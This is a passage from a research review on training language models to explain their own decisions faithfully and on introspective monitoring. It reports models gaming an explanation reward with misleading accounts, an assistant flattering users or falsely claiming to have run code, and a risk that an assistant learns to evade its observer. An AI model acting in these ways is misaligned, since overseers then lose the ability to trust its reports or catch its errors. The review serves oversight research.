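Gemini's and Grok's ratings fell after they used the tool, even when they were told that the ratings should reflect only whether submissions were succeeding and that words such as "strain" and "baseline" in the tool's text were cosmetic. (Gemini's figure of −2.41 is unstable, but the plain average was still −1.71.) The placebo interpretation doesn't make these ratings accurate. Even if the tool had changed some internal state, the ratings were not supposed to measure that, and submissions were doing no better.

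Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, never used the tool. Szeider describes this as getting around the framing rather than overriding it. This was also sensible, since an agent that accepts that a tool's promises are cosmetic has little reason to use it. The result doesn't show whether the model's ratings would have fallen if it had used the tool.

### What "aversiveness" refers to

Deciding between the two interpretations requires knowing what the ratings stand for. Szeider uses "aversiveness" only for the numbers and words that the models produce, and does not claim that the models feel anything. But a reader who sees a rating of 6 out of 7 will think of distress, and nobody has identified anything in these networks that corresponds to the number. The ratings meet the first half of semantic meaningfulness, since readers understand the word, but whether they meet the second half remains open.

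An experimenter can check an agent's claim that a file is locked by looking at the file, but has no equivalent record of the agent's distress. Training a model to give particular distress ratings in particular situations would teach it the trainer's assumptions about when an agent ought to be distressed.

The models' descriptions are also inconclusive. In one pair of reports, Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" and a rating of 5 to "cautiously optimistic" and a rating of 3. But when Szeider sorted all the descriptions into positive, negative and neutral, the proportions hardly changed after the models used the relief tool, with positive ones rising from 34.5% to 39.4%. If the descriptions and ratings reflect the same state, it is odd that only the ratings changed clearly, though three categories may be too coarse to show a small shift.

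A researcher with access to a model could look for activations that predict its ratings in runs without the relief tool, then check whether using the tool changes those activations. The researcher could then alter the activations directly and see how the ratings and the agent's behaviour change, including how soon it stops resubmitting and tries something else. If the tool changed only the ratings, the first interpretation would look more likely. If the tool also changed the activations, and altering them directly changed how long the agent persisted, the ratings would refer to something real in the computation, though "readiness to change approach" might be a better name for it than "aversiveness".

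## Training models to explain themselves accurately

A developer can't train a model to give accurate distress ratings, because nobody knows what the right rating would be. Explanations of decisions pose a milder version of the same problem. There is no record of a model's true reasons to train on, and training on explanations written by people would reward plausibility rather than accuracy. But researchers can run experiments on the model, such as testing whether a particular word changed its answer, and train it on the results.

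### Rewarding explanations that name real influences

Cheah and colleagues insert a phrase into a question and reward the model for mentioning the phrase if and only if it changed the model's answer. With I = 1 if the answer changed and M = 1 if the explanation mentions the phrase, the reward is

r = 1 if M = I, and 0 otherwise.

Some phrases were random single words, and others were opinions, such as a teacher's or a colleague's, in favour of a wrong answer. Half the phrases were influential, so a model that always or never mentioned the phrase would average 0.5. For each question, the model wrote 16 explanations of an answer it had already given, and training made the better-rewarded ones more likely.

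The table shows the phi correlation between influence and mention before and after training. The new datasets contained types of question that weren't in the training data.

| Model and type of phrase | Familiar datasets | New datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, random words | 0.048 → 0.536 | −0.073 → 0.070 |
| Qwen3-8B, random words | 0.210 → 0.404 | 0.069 → 0.093 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, opinions | 0.038 → 0.664 | 0.012 → 0.246 |
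| Qwen3-8B, opinions | 0.058 → 0.607 | 0.048 → 0.691 |

The models learned to disclose the influence of opinions, and this carried over to new datasets, especially for Qwen3-8B, but what they learned about random words hardly carried over.

Cheah and colleagues also tried the simpler method of fine-tuning the models to say yes or no when asked whether a phrase had changed their answer. Qwen3-8B's replies about random words reached a correlation of 0.552 with the truth. But when the fine-tuned models had to explain their answers, they still failed to name the influences they had learned to detect.

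### Constructed one-word explanations

Instead of waiting for a model to write a good explanation and rewarding it, researchers can construct one for the model to imitate. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, did this for two versions of Tulu 2, a language model built on Llama 2. They masked each word of an input in turn and measured how much the model's confidence in its prediction fell:

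I(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x with w masked),

where ŷ is the model's original prediction. The word with the largest effect became the explanation. If the model had called "I hate waking up early" negative, for example, the constructed explanation might be "hate". The researchers also made explanations of two other kinds from the same word, one that masked it in the sentence and one that replaced it to reverse the prediction ("I love waking up early").

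An explanation passes the test if editing the input accordingly changes the model's prediction. Even the constructed explanations mostly failed, presumably because many predictions don't depend on any single word. For the smaller model, masking the word chosen for the constructed explanation changed the prediction in 34.2% of cases, compared with 12.4% for the word the model itself named.

Training on 50,000 of these examples improved the scores in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and kind of explanation. When the larger model classified tweets as positive or negative, the pass rate rose from 14.0% to 25.5% for named words, from 11.0% to 20.4% for masked sentences and from 30.3% to 59.5% for reversed ones. Models trained instead on the correct classifications became more accurate, but their explanations usually improved little or got worse.

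### Learning from investigated errors

Inserted phrases are convenient because the experimenter knows where to look for an influence, but when a model makes a strange mistake in ordinary use, someone first has to find the cause. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated that search with a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits).

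CHIVE runs a model 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks out unexpected behaviour and investigates it with 5 to 15 experiments. Each experiment edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate judge checks whether the results support the proposed explanation. An investigation costs about one or two dollars.

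In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum, with inputs named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. After the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made this mistake in 1 of 30 responses. The original names had apparently led it to describe what such a function should do instead of following the arithmetic.

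Karvonen and colleagues take their labels from the individual experiments rather than from the investigator's written explanation, which may be partly wrong or miss a cause. They label the claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed it by at most 15. The false claims are hard to dismiss by common sense, since the investigator thought each one promising enough to test.

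The CHIVE researchers then trained models to judge such claims about their own behaviour. Both Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B improved on new investigations and on prompts from a different source. They also got better at saying whether removing a planted hint would change their answer, although their training didn't target hints. The larger model had investigated itself, so it didn't need a stronger model to supply the explanations.

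Training the models to give open-ended explanations worked less well. The researchers asked each model why it had given an answer and checked whether it attributed the answer to the hint when it should have. Only the larger model improved notably, from 0.59 (near chance) to 0.68. When other models used the trained models' explanations to predict the effects of edits, the weaker predictors became more accurate and the stronger ones less accurate.

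### Learning from interpretability experiments

The three methods so far use only the model's inputs and outputs, so they can't teach it to describe its computation. Tools that read activations might supply information about that computation, but Karvonen and colleagues found that three such tools, including natural language autoencoders, didn't help a strong model predict the effects of edits. The autoencoders' descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of true claims.

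Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models on the results of interpretability experiments, some of which intervene on the network. They used three kinds of question:

- What kind of text activates a given direction in the network's activations? An answer might be "city names".
- What happens to the output if an activation from one sentence replaces the corresponding one in another? If the original begins "Paris is the capital of" and the replacement comes from a sentence about Rome, the model might switch from France to Italy.
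- Would the answer to a multiple-choice question change without the hint at the end, and if so, to what?

After training, Qwen3-8B exactly predicted the result of an activation swap in 64.0% of cases, compared with 5.0% without training. For the effect of removing a hint, the figures were 83.4% and 8.9%. The untrained model hardly ever reported that a hint had made a difference.

The first kind of question matters for semantic meaningfulness because a correct answer connects English words to something identifiable inside the network. The other methods connect a word such as "teacher" only to an effect on behaviour. Still, describing what activates a direction falls far short of explaining a decision, and the labels contain the mistakes of the tool that made them. On one measure, the trained model's descriptions of features scored slightly better than the labels the researchers treated as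 correct.

### Reporting learned decision weights

Researchers can also check a model's explanations by creating the reasons for its choices themselves. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and Morris, 2025) studied models that had learned to give particular weights to the attributes of a choice. Suppose a model learns to give rent twice the weight of floor space when choosing between flats. If it later describes how much each matters to it, a researcher can compare that description with the weights it learned.

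The models reported their weights accurately even before they were trained to explain themselves, and that training made their reports more accurate. The improvement extended at least partly to complex decisions that fine-tuning hadn't taught them to make. This makes the result more useful, because developers rarely know what weights a model has learned on its own.

This kind of report describes how much each attribute matters across many decisions. The model could correctly report that rent counts twice as much as floor space without knowing how its network combines the two, as with Claude's account of addition.

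### Introspection as privileged, causal self-consistency

A model trained this way might learn to examine itself or just learn facts about its behaviour. In *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li proposes a testable definition, under which a model is introspective if it shows "privileged, causal self-consistency" between its explanations of itself and its mechanisms or behaviour.

Self-consistency means that the model's descriptions of its own behaviour are accurate. If a medical model changes its diagnosis to agree with the user, it should say that the user's suggestion influenced it. Causality means that a change in either the behaviour or the description produces a matching change in the other. If developers train the model to stop deferring to users, its description should change too, and if they train it to say that it ignores users' suggestions, it should begin to ignore them.

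Li's condition is broader than causal faithfulness, because an explanation given after an action can meet it if retraining the model changes both its explanations and its later actions. She accepts that nobody may be able to guarantee that the two match for every kind of change.

The word "privileged" adds the requirement that the model describe itself better than an outsider with the same resources could. Without this requirement, a model could pass by running experiments on itself and reporting the results, which an outsider could do just as well.

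### Changing the explanation or changing the behaviour

Belinda Li points out that training can make a model's explanations and behaviour match more closely by changing either one.

All the methods above aim to change the explanations. If they work, they improve faithfulness directly, because the model's account comes closer to what the experiments found. Their effect on semantic meaningfulness depends on how closely the wording is checked during training. Cheah and colleagues' reward encourages a model to write "teacher" when the teacher's opinion changed its answer, but it doesn't depend on what the sentence says about the teacher.

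Training can make a false explanation true by changing the model's behaviour. Suppose the medical model says it bases diagnoses only on symptoms but actually defers to users. If training stopped the deference, the same explanation would be faithful to the model's new behaviour, though still false about earlier diagnoses. This can also make the explanation more meaningful, because its words come to correspond to something the model does. Self-talk training and *Self-CTRL*, which trains models to follow their stated rules, work partly in this way.

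Li expects this second direction to act as a regulariser, a pressure towards simpler behaviour that people can describe and predict. That could make diagnoses worse if the best way to make them is hard to put into words. Changing the explanations and the behaviour at the same time is also risky, because they could come to match only under a meaning that ordinary readers wouldn't share. For example, a model might learn to say "I ignore users' suggestions" when it ignores only those from hesitant users. To prevent this, whoever scores the match has to read the explanation as an ordinary reader would.

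### Does a model have an advantage in explaining itself?

Researchers usually test for privileged access by training a second model on the same data about the first and comparing how accurately the two models describe the first. This is fairer than the swap test that Mayne and colleagues used, because the second model is trained on data about the model it describes.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3.6-27B with an extra role, the observer, that answers questions about the assistant. The observer shares the assistant's weights and can use the computation behind the assistant's responses. In training, the observer predicted what the assistant would do before seeing a response, or inferred a hidden instruction, such as one to talk like a pirate, from the response alone.

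The tests measured how well the observer could detect misbehaviour by the assistant, such as flattering the user or claiming to have run code that it hadn't. The score, AUROC, is the chance that the observer rates a randomly chosen case of the behaviour higher than a randomly chosen case without it, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect observer would score 1.

| What the model had to judge | Model trained to describe itself | Other models trained on the same data |
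|---|---|---|
| Result of an activation swap (Li and colleagues) | 64.0% exactly right | 54.1% |
| Effect of removing a hint (Li and colleagues) | 83.4% exactly right | 58.1% |
| Whether the assistant misbehaved (*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*) | 0.907 | 0.684 and 0.647 |
| Effect of editing a prompt (Karvonen and colleagues) | No clear advantage | No clear disadvantage |

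The CHIVE researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about each model. Surprisingly, each predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as its own. All the trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which only read the transcripts. The researchers note that earlier work by Binder and colleagues also found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour when the task was to predict the influence of hints. The CHIVE researchers don't know why Li and colleagues did find an advantage with the same two models.

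A hint's influence may depend on whether the model already knows the answer. The model can consult its own knowledge of the question, while an outsider may know different facts. But a careful outsider may be able to see the cause of an odd response to a prompt, such as a misleading name in a program, just as easily as the model can. This wouldn't explain Binder and colleagues' result.

The positive results also have alternative explanations. The two outsiders in the observer experiment may have been poor judges of misbehaviour, since they scored below a more capable model that had no special training and reached 0.828 by reading transcripts. The paper also acknowledges that its observer might be modelling the assistant from the outside, as any predictor would.

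In Li and colleagues' experiments, the advantage also extended to closely related models. Llama 3.1 8B's descriptions of its own features scored 76.2 out of 100. For the same features, descriptions by its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, scored 77.0, and those by Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Li and colleagues think the advantage comes from having similar activations. If so, a closely related model could explain an agent as well as the agent could explain itself. The advantage is also useful when training data is limited. With 0.8% of the data, Llama 3.1 8B had already reached 71% of its final score, compared with 35% for Qwen3-8B.

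### Learning the metric instead of the skill

A model can score well on any training signal without explaining itself well. In one of Cheah and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-8B had to say whether a description of a cyclist riding down the road implied that he was fixing his bike. It answered "no", but switched to "maybe" (option C) when the question added that a colleague favoured that answer. After training, it argued for "maybe" from the description alone and then added, "The colleague's answer of C is correct."

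That explanation earned the full reward because it mentioned the colleague. But a reader would think the model had reached its answer independently and found that the colleague agreed. In another case, a trained model earned the reward by repeating an answer option that happened to contain the inserted word "tutorially".

Cheah and colleagues looked for two ways of gaming the reward. The cruder one is copying more of the question, and the trained models didn't do this when they correctly mentioned a phrase. Their explanations did become shorter, particularly when they didn't mention the phrase. The researchers interpret this as caution, and warn that shorter explanations may leave out context that an overseer needs.

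The half-and-half data also makes the scores look more useful than they would be in practice, because phi falls when influential phrases are rare, as they may be there.

Doi and colleagues checked whether their models were just repeating a memorised list of words. A model trained on tweets tended to name negations and emotional words such as "hate". When it explained how it had sorted news headlines by topic, it named words such as "Iraq", "Google" and "stocks". It wasn't using a fixed list, but most readers could have guessed these words would matter. Belinda Li gives a similar warning about "Paris is the capital of", where anybody can see that "Paris" matters more than "the", so good training examples have to include cases where the obvious answer is wrong.

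CHIVE selects for such cases, and the resulting improvement on hints is the best evidence here that training can teach more than a single test format. It is less clear that the models learned about themselves, because outsiders did equally well. They may have learned more about what misleads language models in general, which would still make their predictions more accurate.

### Training changes the behaviour being explained

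An explanation that was accurate when training began may be wrong by the end, because the same weights produce both the explanations and the decisions. Belinda Li sees three options: regenerate the labels continuously, regenerate them periodically, or keep the old ones and hope the behaviour doesn't change much.

Cheah and colleagues labelled the influential phrases once, using the original model, and kept those labels during training. They warn that some of the improvement could come from the model's decisions moving towards these labels instead of its explanations becoming more accurate. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that the evaluation also used the original decisions. If so, the high scores may partly describe the original model instead of the trained one. They didn't measure how far the decisions had moved, and they suggest recomputing the labels at every step.

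Doi and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy from their training, but in their results, the larger model's accuracy at sorting headlines fell from 81.5% to 59.7% after it was trained to name important words, while its accuracy on tweets rose from 71.2% to 78.8%. These shifts matter because their test counts an explanation as faithful if a small edit changes the prediction. A model whose predictions had become easier to change would pass more often even if it chose its words no better. Masking random words before and after training would show how much of the improvement came from this greater sensitivity to edits.

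Li and colleagues avoid the problem by training a copy of the model to explain the original, which stays fixed. The labels therefore remain correct, but the model giving the explanation is no longer quite the same as the one that made the decision. This is reasonable for an auditor who can keep both models.

The observer project trains one set of weights for both the observer and the assistant, and uses a further training step to keep the assistant close to its original behaviour. The assistant's responses still shifted somewhat. The observer scored 0.899 on the changed assistant, slightly below the earlier 0.907. The score from asking the assistant itself about its conduct improved from 0.776 to 0.892. The researchers can't tell whether the assistant became more honest about itself or its misbehaviour became easier to detect.

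*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* also cites a more encouraging result from Guo and colleagues, who found that trained explanations followed a model's current behaviour. According to their title, this happened "despite fixed supervision", meaning that nobody had updated the labels. If this holds more widely, outdated labels may do less damage than expected. But the observer paper recommends against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, since the assistant might learn to evade the observer.

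### From one kind of question to another

Training on one kind of influence may not help with another. Cheah and colleagues highlight a phi of 0.178 as a sign that Llama learned a general rule from random words and applied it to opinions. But their results table gives that figure for transfer from opinions to random words, and only 0.057 for transfer from random words to opinions. Both effects are small, and Qwen3-8B showed no comparable gain in either direction on the familiar datasets.

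The results from constructed explanations are mixed. Training the larger model to name important words in tweets raised its pass rate on two other tasks by 7.2 and 4.4 percentage points. It also helped with the other two kinds of explanation for tweets, even though they require the model to write an altered sentence instead of naming a word. But models trained on those other kinds struggled to explain their answers on unfamiliar tasks.

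Success with hints has been a particularly poor guide to how well a method works elsewhere. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 percentage points on hints but only 2 points on more general questions. CHIVE's training transferred in the other direction, from varied real cases to hints, which suggests that variety in the training data helps. The observer experiments also suggest this, since training on a mixture of predictions and hidden instructions scored 0.904, compared with 0.878 for predictions alone and 0.890 for hidden instructions alone.

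Most of these successes involve questions that name a possible cause and ask whether it mattered. A user who asks why an agent deleted a database usually has no particular cause in mind. Open-ended explanations suit such users better, but they gained least from CHIVE's training. The observer can also answer open-ended questions, but researchers evaluated it only on yes-or-no judgements about behaviour they already knew to look for.
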